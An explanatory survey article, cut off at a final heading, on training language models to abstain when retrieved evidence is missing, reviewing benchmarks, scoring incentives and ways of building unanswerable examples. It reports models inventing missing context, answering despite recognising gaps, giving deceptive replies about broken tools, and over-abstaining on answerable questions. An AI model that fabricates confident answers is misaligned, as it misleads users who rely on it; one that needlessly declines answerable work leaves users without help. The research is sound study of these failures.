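# Training language models to abstain when supporting evidence is missing or has been removed

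## What it means to abstain for lack of evidence

A language model often has to answer a question from a text it is given, such as a contract, a medical record, or a page of search results. Abstention is an explicit statement by the model that it cannot answer the question from that text. Researchers who train models to abstain want them to answer when the text contains enough evidence and abstain otherwise.

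The context is the material supplied with the question. In many systems software selects it, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component called the retriever fetches documents from an archive and a language model, the answering model, writes an answer from them. Retrievers sometimes miss relevant documents, and the answering model isn't warned when they do.

Parcalabescu's *Bounding Hallucinations*, an article from the AI company Aleph Alpha, illustrates the problem with a supplier contract. One clause requires the buyer to notify the supplier of a defect within ten working days of discovering it, and another requires the notice to be in writing. A buyer discovered a defect fifteen working days ago and has now notified the supplier by signed letter. Is the notice in time?

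- With the deadline clause in the context, the right answer is no, because fifteen is more than ten.
- Suppose the retriever misses that clause and returns only the rule about writing. The right answer is now that the retrieved text does not settle the question, since nothing in it sets a deadline.
- The plausible wrong answer is yes. The model takes the one rule in front of it, finds that a signed letter satisfies it, and concludes that the notice is in time.

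Parcalabescu imagines a system that gets nine of ten questions right. The wrong answer reads as smoothly as the others and nothing marks it as a guess, so somebody has to check all ten to find it. Abstaining on the tenth question wouldn't give the model any more knowledge, but it would show the user which question to look into.

### Sufficient context and decisive evidence

The deadline clause is the decisive evidence, the part of the context without which the question cannot be answered. Context is sufficient when it contains everything the answer requires. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines this formally. The pair of a question Q and a context C has sufficient context if and only if there is a plausible answer A′ to Q given the information in C.

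Joren and colleagues use "plausible" to mean that A′ must be the right kind of answer, so a question about a birthplace needs a location. Under the definition alone, "yes" might qualify in the contract case, since it is the right kind of answer to a yes/no question. Their informal version is stricter and rules this out by requiring the context to contain all the information necessary for a definitive answer.

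A context is sufficient if a reader can infer the answer from it, even if the answer's words don't appear. In one of their examples, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the context places him in Paris. This is insufficient because Texas also has a Paris. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, even though the word "France" never appears. Inferences that the context doesn't support don't count. For example, Bob's birthplace can't be inferred from his mother's.

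A model also has memory, meaning whatever it learned in pre-training and can state without the context. Joren and colleagues think it should use memory to fill gaps in the context. Their ideal model answers correctly whenever the context and its memory together suffice, and otherwise abstains or asks for more information. Parcalabescu is stricter, arguing that a model that gives the right answer when the context no longer contains it has answered from memory and should have abstained. The drawback of the strict rule is that a model following it will decline to name the capital of Australia if the retriever returns a page about something else. The rule makes most sense for private documents like the supplier contract, where memory can only supply what such contracts usually provide.

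Under the strict rule, an answer is unsupported if the context does not settle the question, even if the answer is true. For example, a model given only the rule about writing that replies "no, the notice is late" is correct, but its answer is still unsupported. Lucky answers like this are common on yes/no questions because, as Joren and colleagues point out, a guess has an even chance of being right.

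### Missing facts, false facts, unknown facts and harmful requests

It is easy to confuse abstention for lack of evidence with the right response to three other situations.

The context may contain false information. Suppose the retriever returns an outdated version of the contract with a deadline of twenty working days. This context is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, and a model that answers "yes, in time" has read it correctly but gives a wrong answer. Parcalabescu also distinguishes grounding (the answer follows from the context) from truth. A model that has learned to look for missing evidence finds nothing missing here, so handling false evidence requires other methods.

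Evidence can also be missing because the model has no document to consult and doesn't know the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Benchmarks such as SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, test for this, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a grader that marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The gap here is in the model's memory, which nobody can check by reading, as they could check the context. Kalai and colleagues tie such gaps to how often a fact occurs in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays there occur exactly once, they expect a model fresh from pre-training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

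The last case is a harmful request, such as the buyer asking for help backdating the letter. A model may decline because of what the buyer would do with the help, and more evidence would not change that reply. A model that abstained because the clause was missing, however, would answer once it had the clause. The two are easy to confuse because Parcalabescu sometimes calls abstention "refusing" as well.

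### The two errors

Leaving the other three situations aside, the context is either sufficient or not, and the model either answers or abstains.

| | The model answers | The model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Sufficient context** (deadline clause present) | Right behaviour: "No, the notice is late." | Over-abstention: "The contract does not settle this." |
| **Insufficient context** (deadline clause missing) | Unsupported answer: "Yes, the notice is in time." | Right behaviour: "These clauses set no deadline." |

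A model can also misread a sufficient context and answer wrongly. Better abstention can at most partly fix this third kind of failure.

A model can eliminate one of the errors in the table by always abstaining and the other by always answering, so either error rate alone is little evidence of how well it abstains. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) measures the two separately in a small test of 50 items. Its composite abstention system reduced the rate of answering when the model should have abstained to between 0 and 4% on three OpenAI models. With two of them, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the system also abstained on 10% of the items that had an answer. That is five questions at most, so the exact figure means little, but the problem would not have shown up in a hallucination rate alone. The paper's second test has 100 questions with no context, where abstaining is always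 correct, so a system that abstained on every question would get a perfect score.

### Why ordinary training produces guessing

Most benchmarks score an answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and they also give 0 for an abstention. Let p be the probability that the model's best guess is right. The expected score for guessing is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

and the score for abstaining is 0. Guessing wins whenever p is above zero. In the contract case without the deadline clause, a coin flip earns half a point on average. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, uses the example of a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1-in-365 chance. That is a terrible guess and it still beats "I don't know".

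Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of scoring, whatever a test-taker believes about the answer key. Under every answer key, at least one response other than abstaining earns the point. Since the number of plausible responses is finite, at least one of them must have a positive chance of earning it, while abstaining always earns nothing.

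They call the proof trivial, and I don't think anyone would dispute it; the premise that abstentions score zero carries all the weight.

Of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer with factual errors. Abstaining does earn credit on questions whose answer key lists "cannot be answered" as the correct response.

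Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that benchmark scores influence training indirectly, because developers use them to choose data, architectures and algorithms. To show the effect of such choices, the researchers added a simple safeguard to four frontier models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who went by accuracy alone would have rejected it. When the researchers subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the safeguard improved every model's score, by 7 to 23 points.

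Their comparison of two OpenAI models shows the same thing more starkly:

| SimpleQA result | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |

The model o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that errors carried no penalty. GPT-5-mini then abstained on only 1.5% of questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. GPT-5-mini could therefore have guessed correctly on at least some of the questions it had abstained on, and abstaining on those had lowered its score under ordinary scoring.

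These experiments concern memory, and none of them removes a clause from a document. Kalai and colleagues note that the same incentive applies when a model can search, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive. In the contract case, the correct answer in the answer key is "no". A model without the deadline clause scores zero if it answers "these clauses set no deadline", the same as if it wrongly answers "yes", and it scores a full point if it guesses "no".

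Training also encourages guessing in more direct ways. Parcalabescu observes that standard training sets pair questions with answers, so most examples teach the model to answer and few teach it to notice that evidence is missing. Human feedback can also encourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), reward models, which score a model's replies during training, learn to favour confident and fluent answers from the people who rated the examples. But Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that human feedback reduces hallucinations such as common misconceptions. Developers can change the incentive to guess by rewarding abstentions, which *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports is an effective way to control the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

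### How a model can notice a gap

Parcalabescu argues that it is fair to expect the model to abstain even though it never saw the missing clause, because it does not need to know that anything was removed. To decide whether the notice was in time, the model needs a deadline to compare the fifteen days with. It can check the retrieved clauses for one, and none of them sets it. A lawyer with the same file would reach the same conclusion without knowing that a page had been removed.

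The check is to work out what a settled answer requires and then look for it in the context. Neither step uses the original document. Given only the retrieved clauses, the model cannot determine whether the retriever missed the deadline or the contract never had one, so its reply should be the same in either case.

There is some evidence that models can judge whether a context contains enough information to answer a question. Joren and colleagues had people label 115 question-context pairs as sufficient or insufficient, then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, the same task with instructions and one worked example. It agreed with the human labels 93% of the time without seeing the correct answers. A simpler method, checking whether the correct answer appears in the context, agreed only 81% of the time despite using the answer key. The set is small, and the model was asked only to judge sufficiency,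 so it may not make that judgement when asked to answer a question.

The first step can also be harder than the contract example suggests. The question "Is the notice in time?" makes it fairly obvious that the answer needs a deadline. If the buyer had asked "Is the notice valid?", the rule about writing would seem enough to answer it, and only a reader who already knew that such contracts tend to set deadlines would look for one. So even under the strict rule, the model can use its memory to decide what to look for in the contract, but it must take the terms from the contract alone.

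## How models without this training handle missing evidence

Models not specifically trained to abstain do so reliably on some kinds of unanswerable question and almost never on others. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, June 2025), the widest survey, tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. The models included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. All date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores describe that generation.

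The datasets cover six reasons for abstaining, such as a false premise or an event too recent for the model to know about. In the scenario closest to the contract case, the context leaves out a fact the answer depends on. For example, a dog owner with a prescription for 5 mg/kg of prednisone asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers built three more datasets like this from maths and science tests by deleting everything before the final question.

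The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A request for clarification or an answer with enough caveats also counts as abstaining. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, labeled the responses. Its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so a difference of a few points between models is weak evidence that one abstains more often than the other.

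### Scale, format and reasoning

Recall was nearly perfect on a set of questions about unknowable things, such as future events, but close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions whose unanswerable versions omit all information about the patient.

Question format may explain some of this spread. With the context removed, OpenAI's o1 at its default setting abstained on 95% of GSM8K word problems, which call for a free-form answer, compared with 78% of GPQA science questions and 70% of MMLU maths questions, which are multiple-choice. MediQ is also multiple-choice, and a list of options gives a model something to pick even when the facts are missing. But the datasets also differ in subject and difficulty, so format is only a plausible explanation.

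Larger models did no better. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had average recalls of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.68.

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, did worse than the ordinary models from which their developers had made them. AbstentionBench has two such pairs:

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
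| s1.1 32B, its reasoning version | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, its reasoning version | 0.81 | 0.46 |

Training for reasoning raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points but lowered abstention recall by 20 to 28 points. The reasoning models often invented the missing context and then solved the completed problem. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat on GSM8K and fell on another set of maths problems.

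Two pairs of open models are weak evidence for a claim about reasoning in general. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had an average recall of 0.66, about the same as the ordinary models. More reasoning effort didn't consistently lower its recall either. On GPQA, its recall was 0.63 at low effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high.

The developers of the open Tülu 3 models released a version after each training stage, which helps show where the problem arises. Abstention improved over training in most scenarios but got worse when the context lacked a needed fact. The sharp drop came in the first stage, when the model learns to imitate example replies. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that few of those examples had missing context. The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, also lowered recall, as one would expect from rewarding only right answers. The effect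 was small, with average recall falling from 0.53 to 0.51 in the 8B model and from 0.67 to 0.66 in the 70B model.

### Recognising the gap and answering anyway

The reasoning models in AbstentionBench often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this behaviour in five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using maths problems altered to have no solution, for instance by deleting a key quantity. The researchers prompted the models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know", with a reason, if a problem lacked information.

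Even with that instruction, the models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems in the main test set and 31% to 82% of those in an easier set. Some of the other replies were unsupported answers, but in others the model reasoned in circles until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens (word fragments), often after writing that information was missing.

Liu and colleagues looked for signs of recognition in two ways:

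- They interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and demanded an answer at once. In more than half of the cases where a model had gone in circles, it could give a correct abstention when interrupted. This also worked on a notable share of the problems that the model had answered with invented facts. Asked to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason.
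- They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate solvable from unsolvable problems. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most of the models.

These results don't establish that models "err knowingly." The request for an explanation reveals that the problem has no answer, so a model could notice the flaw only then. The probe shows that the activations contain information about solvability, but a model might not use it when choosing its reply.

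In a third, more persuasive experiment, Liu and colleagues monitored the internal signal while each model reasoned, and steered the model towards abstaining when the signal indicated an unsolvable problem. Abstention on the main set rose to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on solvable problems changed by between −2.5 and +0.7 points. The signal is therefore accurate enough to guide abstention, and reinforcement learning can train a model to abstain when it recognises an unsolvable problem, without outside monitoring. These results all concern mathematics, and a missing quantity is easier to define than a missing clause in a document.

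Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, altered the activations themselves. They took 64 pairs of questions that were nearly identical, except that the model should abstain on one and answer the other. The difference between the average activations of the two groups gives a direction r, which they scaled to length one. While the model processed a new question, they replaced its activation x at a chosen layer with

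x′ = x + m · r,

where a positive m should promote abstention and a negative m should suppress it.

They computed separate directions for ambiguous questions, questions about invented entities, and harmful requests. In Qwen3-4B, the small model they mainly studied, steering in the middle layers changed abstention in the expected way for all three, except that refusals of harmful requests could not increase because the model already refused them all. But adding a direction also increased abstention on questions the model should have answered. The intervention thus seems to change how readily the model abstains without improving its judgement of when to abstain.

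The three directions overlap slightly, with cosine similarities between 0.09 and 0.19 at the layers where steering worked best (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones). In one example, subtracting the harmful-request direction caused the model to invent an actress for a fictional role that it had previously failed to recognise. Trying to make a model refuse less could therefore also make it guess more. Itai and colleagues checked their findings on only one other model, also small, and none of their questions came with a document that had a passage missing, so it is unknown whether the same directions control abstention in the contract case.

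### Deleting one example from a puzzle

Several AbstentionBench datasets remove the whole context, whereas a retriever often misses just one passage. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) came closer to that situation with 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives examples in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver uses them to work out the rules and translate new phrases. In a puzzle about Pali, two questions require the word *hoti* ("is"), which appears in only one example. Without that example, the puzzle looks almost the same but no longer supplies the word.

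To find such examples, Majmudar and Filatova gave each example j a damage score:

D(j) = the number of questions that need at least one word found in example j and in no other example.

In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example scored above zero. Every puzzle also had two altered versions, one with a random example deleted and the other with the highest-scoring example deleted. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were then told to rely only on the examples and to write "N/A" for any question they could not answer.

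The table counts abstentions on the altered puzzles. An abstention is "new" if the model had attempted the original puzzle.

| Model | All abstentions, out of 106 | New after random deletion | New after targeted deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 10 | 11 |

Claude abstained most often, but this didn't mean it was better at detecting missing evidence. It abstained about as often after random deletions, which may be harmless, as after deletions chosen to do damage.

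The models did much better when they judged the puzzles instead of solving them. Gemini judged 33 of the 46 damaged puzzles unsolvable when given the original puzzle, its answer key and the altered version. When solving the puzzles, it had abstained on four after targeted deletion, including two that it had also left unanswered in their original form. The comparison favors judging, though, because Gemini could see what was missing from the two versions.

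The study doesn't establish how many of the answers were unsupported. In 21 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 0.70 to 0.90. It may have learned published answers during pre-training. All three models occasionally answered correctly even when Majmudar and Filatova removed every example, which suggests memorization. A model might also reconstruct a missing word from parts of other words, which the damage score doesn't capture because it counts only whole words. Parcalabescu's strict rule treats an answer from memory as unsupported, but not a valid reconstruction. The study also counts abstentions by puzzle rather than by question, although most questions in an altered puzzle usually keep their evidence.

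### Withheld inputs in developers' tests

In 2025, OpenAI tested models on chart questions from the CharXiv benchmark with every image removed. According to *Introducing GPT-5*, the earlier reasoning model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also reports a test with broken browsing tools, in which the rate of deceptive replies was 61% for o3 and 11% for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

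During GPT-5's training, OpenAI removed important content from user requests, disabled tools, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. The o3 figures are therefore the better guide to how models behave without such training. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, where the questions are more varied and recall rose from 0.44 to 0.53. GPT-5 and o3 also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reward.

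Later models did not improve on every measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 in health conversations. OpenAI lists seeking less context when information may be missing as one of the model's main weaknesses, but also reports that it is more precise when the context is already adequate.

### More recent models

Later OpenAI models may have had training like GPT-5's, and other developers may do something similar, so results for 2026 models may not show how models behave without it. On some tests, some of these models almost always abstain when they should. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested AI agents that consult satellite images to answer questions about land change. When the evidence was insufficient, GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 35. Ten models abstained in at least 30, but Gemini 3 Flash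 did so in only 5.

Astra got a perfect score, but it also abstained far too often. It abstained in 38.8% of runs on questions that require recognising something in the images, compared with 4.2% for Opus 5.5. It typically stopped after two tool calls, mostly without viewing an image. Astra declined 25 of these questions on all three attempts, but Opus answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time, so the evidence for those 12 was available. A model that can search may over-abstain because it stops searching too soon.

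*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) also found that a model can abstain often without abstaining selectively. It tested eight models on multiple-choice science questions, with the correct option either present or replaced by a wrong one. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing that option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and by 11 at most. The increase was statistically significant for only two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The test removed an answer option rather than a passage from a document, so it is only indirect evidence about the contract case.

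### How far an instruction helps

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to abstain when it lacks evidence, which works well in simple cases. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* tested three older OpenAI models on 100 questions without context, and none abstained by default. With this instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100 questions, and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62.

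Results are similar in robot control. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models commands that included physically impossible and contradictory ones. A defensive prompt raised average abstention from about 0.12 to 0.82 for GPT 5.4 Mini and from 0.19 to 0.92 for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6. These figures don't measure over-abstention.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested a system prompt that told models not to guess when evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was underspecified. The prompt raised recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained, in both ordinary and reasoning models. To check for over-abstention, they also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and found no significant loss. They doubt that a prompt fixes the models' underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

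Adding an option to abstain has a comparable effect. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed the data from scientific tasks and scored models against the original answer key. Claude Opus 5.5 still earned 85% of the credit. When given an option stating that the data were insufficient, it chose that option 59% of the time, and its credit fell to 37%. It never chose the option when the data were intact. Much of its earlier answering was therefore due to having no suitable reply, but it still gave the expected answer without the data in over a third of cases.

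Instructions about abstaining help least when the context looks nearly complete. Allowing GPT-5.4 to write "N/A" in the linguistics puzzles produced no new abstentions, and the models in Liu and colleagues' study missed many unsolvable problems despite an explicit instruction. A likely reason is that an instruction specifies what to do when information is missing but does little to help the model detect that it is missing. Instructions also fail when the context contains misleading evidence, because that evidence appears to supply an answer.

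## How training examples with missing evidence are made

To learn to detect missing evidence, a model needs training examples in which the context isn't enough to answer the question and the target reply is an abstention. Standard question-answering sets contain few of these, so dataset builders make their own. The main risk is a shortcut, which is a feature other than the missing evidence that distinguishes these examples from answerable ones. For instance, if the insufficient contexts are all shorter than the sufficient ones, a model can learn to abstain on short contexts.

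Most methods fix the contexts before training starts. In Merlin-Arthur training, however, a helper and an adversary choose what to hide as training proceeds, based on the answering model's probabilities.

### Random text

The easiest method is to pair a question with a random passage, which almost never contains the answer. For example, a question about a contract might be paired with a paragraph about coral reefs. Nobody has to write new text. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) made such pairs from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with passages that answer them.

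The shortcut here is the topic, and Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, measured how far a model relies on it. They trained T5-XL, an older open language model, on answerable questions from Natural Questions plus the random pairs. Then they had ChatGPT write two kinds of insufficient passage for the test questions:

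- Some passages discuss the question without giving the answer. For "Who is the actor who plays King Joffrey?", the passage praises the actor's performance but never names him.
- Others mention the answer in an unrelated setting. Jack Gleeson, who played Joffrey, walks through Dublin and goes home to paint.

They also trained a second version of the model with added questions from SQuAD 2.0. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) describe that dataset in *Know What You Don't Know*, for which they had people write unanswerable questions about the topic of a paragraph. The table shows how often each version of the model abstained.

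| Training data | Random passage | Related to the question | Mentions the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions and random pairs | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| The same, plus unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100% |

The first version had learned to check whether the passage matched the question's topic. In its training data, passages on the question's topic always contained the answer and random passages almost never did, so the model could get nearly every example right by comparing topics, without looking for the answer. It therefore answered when given the praise for Joffrey's actor, which is on topic. Adding SQuAD 2.0 introduced on-topic passages for which the model should abstain, so comparing topics no longer worked.

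Abdumalikov and colleagues suspect that the 68.1% is explained by memory, because the model recognises the right name in the passage. In another test, they took a model trained only on answerable questions and gave it passages that discussed the question and mentioned the answer without connecting the two. The model copied the correct answer 70.7% of the time. When they replaced the answer with a different name, it copied that name 60.2% of the time, so familiarity seems to account for only about ten points.

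The near-perfect scores in the second row should be read with some caution, because every passage in the table is insufficient. The researchers added only the unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions and don't report how the retrained model did on answerable ones, so it may abstain even when the evidence is sufficient.

Models that abstain when the context is empty may still answer when given a random passage. In *DisentQA*, all the models abstained on more than 99% of empty contexts, but those trained without counterfactual examples abstained on only 28% and 36% of random passages. Counterfactual examples replace the answer in the passage with a different one. Abdumalikov and colleagues found that such examples made no difference to abstention. It is unclear why the two studies disagree.

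### What the retriever returned when it missed

A builder can also run a retriever on real questions and keep the passages it returns when it fails to find the answer. This produces the contexts a deployed system will face, such as the contract question with only the clause about writing.

Confirming that retrieval missed an answer takes more work than retrieval itself. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, checked by hand questions that a dataset had labelled unanswerable. They first searched the linked document and marked the label as wrong if the answer was there. Otherwise they searched the web, and if they found an answer, they recorded a retrieval error. They also counted it as a retrieval error when the answer appeared only in a page's information box, because the dataset's definition of an answer excluded those boxes.

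The dataset also has to include the retrieved text. Annotators for Natural Questions found no relevant passage for 50.5% of the initial questions, but Abdumalikov and colleagues point out that these questions are useless for training because they come without passages.

An older automatic method paired a SQuAD question with another paragraph from the same article that shared words with the question. Rajpurkar and colleagues found two problems with such methods. The new paragraph may contain the answer in different words, and when the retriever has few paragraphs to choose from, the one it picks is often barely relevant, so a model can again learn to abstain by noticing a mismatch in topic. A single retriever may also tend to fail on the same kinds of question, and a model could learn to abstain on those. The data for GRACE, a reinforcement learning method, comes from several retrievers.

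### Deleting the evidence

Deletion starts from an answerable question with its decisive evidence marked, and produces the same context without that evidence. It costs little if the dataset already marks the supporting sentences, as many sets of multi-hop questions do. (A multi-hop question requires combining facts from several places.)

The amount of text deleted affects how obvious it is that a problem can't be answered. Majmudar and Filatova point out that removing the whole text of a maths problem, as AbstentionBench does, makes it trivially unanswerable. They contrast this with TreeCut, which represents a problem as a tree of linked quantities and removes one statement that the answer depends on.

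The text that remains after the deletion also matters. *CORD* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write questions about passages of news text, and hid each passage among others. For the unanswerable test cases, it left out the passage the question was about. Phi-3 3B, a small open model, abstained correctly on 54.8% of these cases before training and 95.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. It reached 98.8% with the CORD method, which also trains the model to give consistent answers when the passages change order. Scores on the answerable cases didn't drop. But most passages in this dataset are irrelevant, so removing the key one may leave nothing on topic, and a model could succeed by noticing that.

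*FaithRL* (2026) removes supporting documents from multi-hop questions but keeps the remaining context relevant, to try to stop a model from identifying the unanswerable cases by their missing keywords. The filtering takes a lot of compute because it samples 32 reasoning paths for every candidate.

A shorter context can also reveal that evidence was deleted. To control for this in testing, *SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026) makes one copy of the context without an evidence sentence and another without an unrelated sentence of exactly the same length from the same paragraph. In training, the first copy would call for abstention and the second for an answer, so the model couldn't use length to decide when to abstain.

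Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, delete single phrases as well as sentences. They choose phrases, such as dates, numbers and adverbs, that can be removed while leaving the sentence grammatical. Removing "within ten working days" from the deadline clause leaves "the buyer must notify the supplier of a defect", which looks like a complete rule. The fact-checking models they tested detected missing dates 63% of the time but missing adverbs only 21%.

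### Questions written to look answerable

SQuAD 2.0 keeps the text and changes the question. Crowdworkers saw a Wikipedia article and wrote up to five questions per paragraph that the paragraph could not answer. Each question had to be relevant to the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and an unnamed 1937 treaty on whales. The question asks for the name of the treaty, and the Act is the plausible wrong answer. For the supplier contract, a worker might ask how many days the supplier has to reply to a notice, because the contract mentions "ten working days" in another context.

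Workers wrote 53,775 such questions. They earned $10.50 an hour and had seven minutes per paragraph, which comes to at least 25 cents a question.

The human-written unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 were much harder for the models of 2018 than automatically generated ones. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested the same models on three kinds of unanswerable question. They scored them by F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer and gives full credit for a correct abstention. The best model scored 89.6 when a program had swapped names, numbers or antonyms into existing questions, 83.0 when questions were paired with paragraphs that shared words with them, and 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0. About half of the wrong answers to SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions exactly matched the tempting wrong answer in the paragraph.

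The wording of the questions still leaves a shortcut. Of 100 unanswerable questions that the researchers inspected, 21 had a swapped name, number or date, 20 used an antonym, and 9 had an added or removed negation. A model can catch many of these by checking whether the question conflicts with a sentence in the paragraph. That check doesn't help when a retriever misses the deadline clause, because the question is sensible and the text is incomplete. The 24 questions that asked for something the paragraph doesn't imply are closer to this case.

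In one sample of 100 questions that people wrote to be unanswerable, 7 were answerable. Automation doesn't necessarily produce more of these errors. *AGent* (2023), a pipeline that creates unanswerable questions automatically, had one answerable question among 100 candidates made from SQuAD and two among 100 made from HotpotQA, a multi-hop dataset.

### Text written or edited by a model

A language model can write the insufficient text from scratch, or rewrite a passage so that it no longer answers the question. For example, it might change the deadline clause to say that the buyer must give notice "promptly". The clause still covers timing, but it no longer establishes whether fifteen days is too late.

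FaithEval, a 2024 benchmark, contains 2,400 unanswerable items. According to *aiXamine* (2025), language models generated and validated the contexts, with additional work by human annotators. *Thomson* (2026) gives an example in which the context has 2009 figures for people who drive alone but only 2015 figures for people who carpool, and the question asks which group was larger in 2009. A model that overlooks one date will answer confidently.

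The training corpus of *OCC-RAG* (2026) combines Wikipedia passages with similar-looking distractors and includes cases whose target reply is "Not enough information". It has many single-fact questions but fewer that combine several facts, because those are harder to generate cleanly.

If a model rewrites only the insufficient contexts, the answering model may learn to recognise them by their style instead of by the missing evidence. Having the same model rewrite the sufficient contexts too should reduce this risk.

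### Matched pairs

A matched pair uses the same question twice, once with the decisive evidence and once without it. The model can't tell the two cases apart from the question or its topic. If length and style also match, the only useful difference is whether the evidence is present.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, built about 25,000 such pairs. Their questions chain simpler ones together. "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba). The unanswerable version takes two steps:

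1. Pick one of the simpler questions at random.
2. Rebuild the context of 20 paragraphs so that the answer to that question appears in none of them.

If the first question is picked, no paragraph may mention Nujoma. Crowdworkers earned about $11,000 for writing the answerable questions, and the unanswerable versions needed no further writing.

The pairs also allow stricter scoring. A model gets zero for a pair if it misjudges the sufficiency of either context, so a model that always answers or always abstains gets zero on every pair. Otherwise, the model gets its score on the answerable version.

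*MIRAGE* (2026) has 100 handmade pairs about charts and screenshots. Its annotations also record the risk that a model could guess the answer from a filename or a template.

Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, extend the pair to four contexts. For the contract, these might be:

- the payment terms, which have no bearing on the question
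- the clause about writing, which is relevant but not enough
- the clauses about writing and the deadline, which together settle the question
- the same two clauses plus a harmless one about delivery.

The researchers discarded a chain if either of the first two contexts revealed the answer, if the third failed to support it, or if the fourth changed it. They made 2,400 chains and used them to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. When trained only on the sufficient contexts, the model never abstained on the insufficient ones. When trained on all four, it abstained on 93.4% of the insufficient ones with the researchers' own training method and 92.5% with an adapted older method. Including insufficient contexts therefore seems to have mattered far more than the choice between the two methods.

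### When the evidence survives deletion

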